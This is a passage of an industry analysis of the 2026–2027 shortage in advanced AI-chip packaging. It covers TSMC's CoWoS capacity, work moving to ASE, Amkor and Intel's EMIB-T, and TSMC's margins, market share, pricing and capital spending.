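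DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) ("TSMC to lead packaging of high-end computing chips in 2027, ASE and Amkor to expand capacity") forecasts that companies other than TSMC will package about 14% of the 26 million high-end cloud accelerators shipped in 2027, or 3.7 million. Those companies will probably have a larger share of packaging capacity, 20 to 32% by the end of 2027 based on the UBS total, which fits the evidence that much of their capacity goes to CPUs. The 3.7 million may also include Chinese accelerators that were never in TSMC's queue, so the overflow probably accounts for fewer.

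### When the shortage might ease

In April TrendForce expected the severe shortage of 2.5D packaging to begin easing slightly by 2027, helped by the overflow and by TSMC expanding its CoWoS capacity by more than 60%. The forecast depends heavily on the overflow, because demand may grow faster than TSMC's capacity. TVBS News, a Taiwanese outlet, reports that CoWoS demand is growing by 80% a year, a figure it attributes to TSMC. Suppose TSMC can make 88 of every 100 packages that customers want. If its capacity then grows by 60% and demand by 80%, it can make 141 of the 180 packages customers want, and the shortfall widens from 12% to 22%. Other packagers would have to make about 18 more packages to keep the shortfall at 12%.

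In September, TrendForce still described TSMC's packaging as undersupplied and expected CoWoS-L to remain the main method for AI chips until 2028, according to 蘇 (2026) in *台積CoWoS-L產能吃緊 Intel EMIB-T能否搶走AI封裝訂單？* ("TSMC's CoWoS-L is tight, can Intel's EMIB-T take AI packaging orders?"). TrendForce gave no new date for the shortage to ease, so its April forecast stands, but it expected the shortage only to "begin to ease slightly".

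Other sources were more pessimistic, with AsiaAI.FYI advising chip designers to expect a bottleneck until at least 2028. Liu reported in September that chip designers and industry sources generally expected the current limits to last longer than the chip shortage after the COVID-19 pandemic. CoWoS has been in short supply since 2023, so its shortage had arguably already lasted longer by then.

Equipment shortages could delay any improvement. According to TVBS News, suppliers were filling only about half of the orders from TSMC and its partners. This is hard to reconcile with TSMC's statement in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion, although TSMC may get its machines ahead of smaller buyers. In that case, the delays would fall mainly on the OSATs, and TrendForce's forecast depends on their extra capacity.

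Forecasts of this market have also been badly wrong before. In mid-2025 DIGITIMES thought a shortage in 2026 was fairly unlikely, partly because of US restrictions on exports to China. It expected TSMC to reach 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. TSMC's estimated capacity turned out to be more than 40% higher, and customers still wanted more. DIGITIMES had underestimated demand, which is also the least certain part of the forecasts for 2027 and 2028.

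Next time, the industry could build too much capacity. On the July call, Gokul Hariharan asked Wei whether supply would still be short at the end of 2027. Wei did not say, but he expected very strong demand until 2029 or 2030, perhaps with a dip before then. Sigmaintell forecasts a possible pullback in the chip market in 2029. According to unclestocknotes, ASE is building for demand in 2029 and 2030, so some of its new plants could open just as orders weaken.

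### Which buyers benefit

Each chip designer has its own supply of wafers, memory and packaging, and one designer's surplus doesn't automatically make up for another's shortage. Take the totals from the earlier example and divide them between two companies:

| | Wafers | HBM | Packaging | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large designer | 60 | 65 | 60 | 60 |
| Small designer | 50 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
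| Total | 110 | 105 | 90 | 90 |

If the large designer gets all 20 units of new packaging, total output doesn't rise, because that designer has no more wafers to package. If the small designer gets them, it can make 40 accelerators instead of 30. Total output then rises by ten instead of 15, because the large designer holds five units of HBM that the small one could have used.

Nvidia resembles the large designer because it has booked over half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026 and 2027 and secured its other inputs early. Google was closer to the small designer in April because, according to TrendForce, it was short of key components. A designer with such shortages gains from EMIB-T only if it can also get the memory and substrates.

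Designers of custom chips have the most to gain relative to their size. An extra 50,000 CoWoS-type wafers a year would be about 6% of Nvidia's estimated demand in 2026, but more than MediaTek's entire demand of 40,000. Their need for extra capacity is also growing. According to 蘇, CoWoS-S has room for two processor chips and eight HBM stacks, and larger designs have to use CoWoS-L. TrendForce expected Amazon and Microsoft to adopt CoWoS-L in 2027, after Meta in 2026. They would then compete for the lines that Nvidia's accelerators already use. Microsoft has another option through its November agreement with Intel, and Amazon was testing EMIB.

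AMD probably gained the most complete packaging in 2026, since it is the likely customer for much of ASE's and Amkor's new CPU work. It also has its own packaging method for accelerators, which Borecraft calls EFB. This method places a silicon bridge on top of an ordinary ABF substrate, and an OSAT can assemble it without TSMC's interposer process. According to the blog, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, plans to keep using both EFB and CoWoS and to divide work between them based on demand.

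Nvidia also benefits from the overflow, more than its large share of CoWoS might suggest. SPIL and Amkor attach many of its packages to substrates, and any custom chip that moves from CoWoS to EMIB frees CoWoS capacity that Nvidia can bid for. Nvidia could gain the largest number of additional accelerators of any company if it has enough wafers and HBM to use that capacity.

### Dependence on Taiwan

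Much of the overflow stays in Taiwan, where ASE, SPIL and Powertech do most of their advanced packaging. Moving work to them from TSMC therefore does little to protect supply from an earthquake or a blockade. TSMC plans 13 new advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad.

Intel's plants in Malaysia and New Mexico and Amkor's in South Korea spread the packaging across more countries. TVBS News describes Malaysia as the leading overflow site for Taiwanese firms that want to reduce their geopolitical risk. The plants abroad would be valuable if a fire or earthquake closed a packaging plant in Taiwan while the wafer factories kept running. However, they would soon run out of processors if Taiwan's wafer production stopped, because most of the processors they package still come from there. Intel's EMIB-T also depends partly on Unimicron,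 a Taiwanese company, for its substrates.

TSMC's Arizona factories make wafers, but for now some of them have to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging and then back. The second Arizona factory is due to start making 3 nm wafers in the third quarter of 2027, while TSMC may not package much there until late 2028. Amkor's Arizona plant and Intel's in New Mexico could fill part of that gap. A chip designer could then have a processor made and packaged in the United States, with HBM probably from South Korea and a substrate from Japan or Taiwan.

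## TSMC's market share, profits and response

TSMC grew faster than it had forecast in 2026, even though packaging work went to other firms throughout the year. TSMC (2026) reported on 16 July that second-quarter revenue was $40.2 billion, 33.7% more than a year earlier. Third-quarter revenue was $46.7 billion, above the top of the company's forecast range, according to 張's transcript of the October earnings call. TSMC then raised its full-year growth forecast from slightly above 40% to about 44%.

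| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 | Forecast for the fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $40.2 billion | $46.7 billion | $52.3–54.3 billion |
| Gross margin | 67.7% | 66.4% | 65–67% |
| Operating margin | 60.3% | 58.7% | 56.5–58.5% |
| 2 nm chips' share of wafer revenue | 3% | 8% | Not given |
| High-performance computing's share of revenue | 66% | 68% | Not given |

TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell by 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter. TSMC attributed the fall mainly to starting up 2 nm production, as did Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). Early wafers from a new process cost more because yields are still improving and the machines are not yet fully used. In July, TSMC expected the 2 nm ramp-up to take three to four points off its margin in the second half of the year. On that estimate,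 the third-quarter margin would have been around 70% without the ramp-up. Gross profit still rose, from about $27.2 billion to $31.0 billion.

A falling margin therefore doesn't show that TSMC was losing packaging work. Losing that work could even raise the margin. If $10 of every $100 in revenue came from packaging at a 50% gross margin, and the other $90 had a 69% margin, TSMC's overall margin would be 67.1%. If a fifth of the packaging work went elsewhere and nothing else changed, the margin would rise to 67.4%, although gross profit would fall by $1.

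### What packaging is worth to TSMC

Published figures for packaging's share of TSMC's revenue differ. Yahoo Finance's *Will TSM's Advanced Packaging Push Unlock a New Growth Phase?* gives roughly 8% for 2025 and more than 10% for 2026. Other published figures are just over 10% for 2025 and the low teens for 2026. TSMC's total revenue for 2026 should be about $176 billion if the fourth quarter lands in the middle of its range, and growth of 44% implies about $122 billion for 2025.

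| Packaging's assumed share of revenue | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, then 10% | $9.8 billion | $17.6 billion | $7.8 billion, or 80% |
| 10%, then 13% | $12.2 billion | $22.9 billion | $10.7 billion, or 87% |

On either pair of figures, TSMC's packaging revenue grew nearly twice as fast as the company as a whole. In dollars, the increase was at least three times that of ASE's LEAP business, which ASE expected to grow from $1.6 billion to a little over $4 billion. Some of this revenue appears in both companies' accounts, because TSMC bills its customer for a whole package and then pays ASE for one step. Even so, TSMC's rivals were taking part of a fast-growing market in which TSMC's own revenue was also rising.

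An average of about 10% understates how much packaging matters for AI accelerators, since many of TSMC's other chips need no advanced packaging. Suppose, for illustration, that a 3 nm wafer sells for $20,000 and yields 40 working processors. Two processors then bring in $1,000. If TSMC also charges $1,000 to package them, half of what it earns from that accelerator comes from the back end. The arrangements for moving work out of TSMC would then have very different effects:

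| What happens to the accelerator | TSMC's revenue | What TSMC pays out |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC makes and packages it | $2,000 | Nothing |
| TSMC subcontracts the on-substrate step for $200 | $2,000 | $200 |
| The chip designer has the wafers packaged elsewhere | $1,000 | Nothing |
| Another foundry makes the processors too | $0 | Nothing |

Actual prices vary widely between products, but the example helps explain why analysts kept asking about a business that brings in only about a tenth of TSMC's revenue.

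### Measures of market share

TSMC's market share was anything from 44% to 86%, depending on what one counts.

| Measure | What it counts | TSMC's share |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, third quarter of 2025 | Revenue of foundries | About 71% |
| IDC, forecast of March 2026 | Revenue of foundries, OSATs, mask makers and non-memory chipmakers with their own factories | 44% |
| UBS's industry total, with 125,000 wafers a month for TSMC, end of 2026 | CoWoS-type packaging capacity | 78% |
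| DIGITIMES, forecast for 2027 | High-end cloud accelerators, by who packages them | About 86% |

TrendForce's measure of foundry market share excludes outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs), so ASE could double its CoWoS work without reducing TSMC's share. TSMC's share would fall significantly only if it lost wafer orders to Samsung, Intel or another foundry.

IDC includes packaging in its market, but the market is so large that the overflow barely affects TSMC's share. In March, IDC forecast a market of about $360 billion, of which TSMC's 44% share would be $158 billion. Moving $1 billion of packaging from TSMC to ASE would lower that share by less than 0.3 points. TSMC's revenue is on course to exceed the $158 billion by about $18 billion. If the rest of the market matched IDC's forecast, TSMC's share would be closer to 47%.

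Capacity is the most sensitive and least certain of the four measures. Based on estimates for the end of 2027, TSMC's share would be between 68 and 80%, so it is unclear even whether the share will rise or fall.

### Does packaging lead to wafer orders?

Analysts raised two separate concerns on the July call, and C.C. Wei answered only one. Haas Liu of Bank of America asked whether competition from EMIB-T could reduce the combined value that TSMC adds in the front end and back end. Wei replied that the two businesses are "two different things", which addresses only the restated question about a gateway to wafer orders. He left Liu's own question unanswered. In the example above, that concern corresponds to the $1,000 that TSMC loses even if it keeps every wafer.

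*C.C. Wei on EMIB, memory envy* (Chen, 2026) described Wei as disputing that rival packaging threatens TSMC's own. Wei argued that other firms' capacity helps TSMC sell more wafers. That argument works well for subcontracting, where TSMC keeps the customer and decides how much work to hand over. It also works for wafers that chip designers send to ASE, SPIL or Amkor, which can't make the processors themselves.

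The argument has a problem in 2026, though, because TSMC's newest wafers were scarce too. If TSMC can already sell every 3 nm wafer it makes, more packaging at Intel or ASE changes which customers get the wafers but does not increase the number sold. The benefit Wei described would mostly come as new 3 nm factories open in 2027 and 2028. Until then, TSMC benefits less directly, because customers can ship their products and fewer processors are left waiting for packaging.

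Intel is the difficult case for TSMC because it sells both packaging and wafer manufacturing. A chip designer that uses EMIB-T has to exchange technical data with Intel, build test packages and learn whether Intel delivers on time. Much of that experience would help the designer decide whether to trust Intel with wafers. Intel could also offer a discount or an earlier place in its packaging queue to customers that buy wafers. A modern accelerator contains several chips, so its designer could start by moving a simpler one, such as an input/output chip, to Intel while TSMC keeps making the main processors. The loss might then be too gradual to show up in TSMC's market share for years.

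Wei argued that changing foundries is hard. Choosing a technology partner, he said, is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven", where an unhappy customer can go to another shop. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley had asked about Samsung's large profits from memory and Intel's support from the US government. Wei answered that money and government help were welcome, but that technology, manufacturing and customers' trust decided who won. Intel can earn that trust too, and a successful packaging project is one of the cheaper ways to do so.

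### Customers that have bought both from Intel

Amazon Web Services comes closest to the path that analysts fear, because Intel named it as a packaging customer three years before announcing an 18A chip for it. But neither company has linked the two decisions, and the 18A chip was a new design, not a processor moved from TSMC.

Microsoft did the reverse, choosing 18A for a chip more than two years before it announced its use of EMIB. If anything, this suggests that a wafer customer may later buy packaging. It also weakens Wei's claim that the two businesses are separate, because Microsoft evidently saw reasons to talk to Intel about both.

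Google would be the most important case, but the June reports that Intel might make its TPU wafers remain unconfirmed, and MediaTek's statements fit much better with TSMC wafers packaged by Intel. On the public evidence, Intel has customers for both packaging and wafer production, but none is known to have moved an accelerator's packaging from TSMC to Intel and then moved production of its processors as well. Chip designers rarely announce such plans years ahead, so one could be under way.

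TSMC's biggest customers are the ones best able to try other suppliers. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres can pay to qualify a second packager, and later a second foundry, much more easily than a start-up can. Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research suggested in July that the top five customers were becoming a larger part of TSMC's business than ever before. Wei said this didn't worry him, because AI was bringing in many new customers too.

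### July's welcome and October's ambition

In October Wei sounded much less generous. According to 张's transcript, he said that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others and wanted to win every opportunity it could. NOWnews's *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026) ("TSMC results call: Wei vows to take all the business") made this its headline. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that supply-chain sources heard TSMC asserting its bargaining power more and more openly.

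Wei made the remark at the end of a passage about 3 nm wafers, after listing new factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. He did not withdraw his earlier statement welcoming other packagers. The two statements are consistent if TSMC wants all the wafer business and is willing, for now, to let others do some of the packaging.

Wei said in October that TSMC was discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk is planning. The form of cooperation was undecided, but Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run the plant. For packaging, by contrast, TSMC buys services from Amkor and interposers from GlobalFoundries, which both run their own factories.

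TSMC has not conceded the back end, however. AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, a machine-written summary of the call, says that TSMC described CoWoS as customers' first choice, and that the GlobalFoundries agreement is part of a strategy of supplying customers with both front end and back end. That strategy is hard to reconcile with TSMC's description of them as "two different things" when an analyst asked about competitors.

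Analysts also asked on both calls what would happen if a rival's packaging failed. In July, Arthur Lai of Macquarie asked whether TSMC would help a customer whose EMIB-T product ran into trouble, and Wei said TSMC would do whatever it could for its customers' business. In October he again avoided a direct promise, saying that getting customers' products to market came first. A designer that tries Intel can therefore hope to return to TSMC, but only if TSMC has capacity. This possibility benefits TSMC because it gives customers less reason to move their wafer production elsewhere as a precaution.

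### Prices

TSMC could have used the shortage to charge much more. When Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked about pricing in July, Wei replied that a sudden fourfold or fivefold price increase would put customers out of business, and that TSMC wanted margins high enough to pay for expansion.

Raising prices only moderately also protects TSMC's position. A very high price for CoWoS would give customers a reason to qualify alternatives, and they might not return. A moderate rise carries less of that risk. If TSMC added 20% to a $1,000 packaging charge, as the unconfirmed October report suggested it might, a customer would pay $200 more. A package containing $10,000 of chips would still be about $700 cheaper at TSMC than at a rival with the old price and a 90% assembly yield, because the customer would have to pay for the chips the rival ruined. TSMC's high yield therefore gives it more room to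 raise prices than one would infer from the capacity figures alone, though that room shrinks as Intel's yield improves.

### Spending and new plants

TSMC is responding to the shortage mainly by building more capacity. It began the year with a capital budget of $52–56 billion and raised it to $60–64 billion in July. Of this, 70–80% is for its most advanced wafer processes, about 10% is for specialised ones, and the remaining 10–20% is for packaging, testing, masks and other items.

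Hariharan asked in July whether competitors' plans affected how much TSMC built, since a market leader shouldn't want a long shortage. Although Wei welcomed EMIB-T in public, he answered that TSMC considered the competition every time it thought about business.

TSMC's spending will probably rise again in 2027. The company has not given a figure, but 张 reports forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey. If the same 10–20% went to packaging and related items, TSMC would spend $7.5 billion to $18 billion on them. The middle of that range is more than ASE's entire capital budget for 2026, which also covers older kinds of packaging, and several times the $2.7 billion Intel plans to spend on Penang equipment over two years.

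In July TSMC also added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, for a total of $265 billion. The new money is for wafer factories at 2 nm and below and for advanced packaging plants. Wei said it would probably pay for at least four more plants, front-end and back-end combined, but he gave no schedule because that would depend on the market. In October he said a team was also assessing Texas. Some of the 13 plants that TSMC is building in Taiwan are for packaging, but the company has not said how many.

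Until TSMC packages chips in Arizona itself, it can rely on its agreement with Amkor. In *TSMC, Amkor Form Packaging/Test Partnership*, LaPedus describes TSMC as the buyer of Amkor's services, which makes Amkor a subcontractor. TSMC can therefore offer American customers a finished package without sending them to negotiate with a competitor.

The agreement with GlobalFoundries is similar but much smaller, at $400 million a year, or about 2% of TSMC's estimated packaging revenue in 2026. GlobalFoundries' shares rose by as much as 7% after the deal, according to Taipei Times' *GlobalFoundries rallies after US$2bn TSMC deal* (2026). 钛媒体 notes that the agreement provides a framework for adding capacity later, so it could grow if TSMC needs more interposers than planned.

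### CoPoS and a possible answer to EMIB

Wei said TSMC is developing CoPoS (chip-on-panel-on-substrate), its planned successor to CoWoS, to cut costs. The saving depends mainly on how much more a panel costs to process than a wafer.

The rough layout used for the earlier capacity estimates fits nine square 9-reticle interposers on a 310 mm panel and five on a wafer. If a panel cost the same to process as a wafer, each interposer would be 44% cheaper. If it cost 50% more, the saving would fall to 17%, and at 80% more it would disappear. For 5.5-reticle interposers, which waste less of a wafer's area, the saving would disappear at 60% more. CoPoS therefore helps most with very large packages, where EMIB-T has its best chance of undercutting TSMC.

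Laura Chen of Citigroup asked in July about TSMC's work with glass substrates. Wei said that most packages still used CoWoS and that TSMC was developing a cheaper alternative with substrate makers. He added that a line he had announced a few quarters earlier would need about another year to mature. If he meant the CoPoS pilot line, it should be ready around the middle of 2027. That timing matches TrendForce's forecast, but mass production would then come about a year after Intel's planned ramp of its nine-reticle package.

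TSMC is also reportedly working on a method like EMIB, though this is unconfirmed, and Wei's remark about substrate makers could refer to such a project or to CoPoS. The project would make commercial sense because customers that had designed chips for EMIB could return to TSMC with fewer changes. But TSMC would need the same hard-to-make substrates as Intel, from some of the same suppliers, so the project would add little supply until those suppliers improved their yields.

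For the next two years, TSMC's position depends on CoWoS-L, which TrendForce expects to remain the main packaging method for AI chips through 2028. TSMC could lose substantial business even if that forecast is correct. If Google moved three million TPUs to Intel in 2028, they would equal only about 12% of the 26 million high-end accelerators that DIGITIMES expects the industry to ship in 2027. The forecast also covers the packaging method regardless of supplier, so designs like CoWoS-L, including SPIL's FOEB, could stay dominant while TSMC packaged a smaller share of them.
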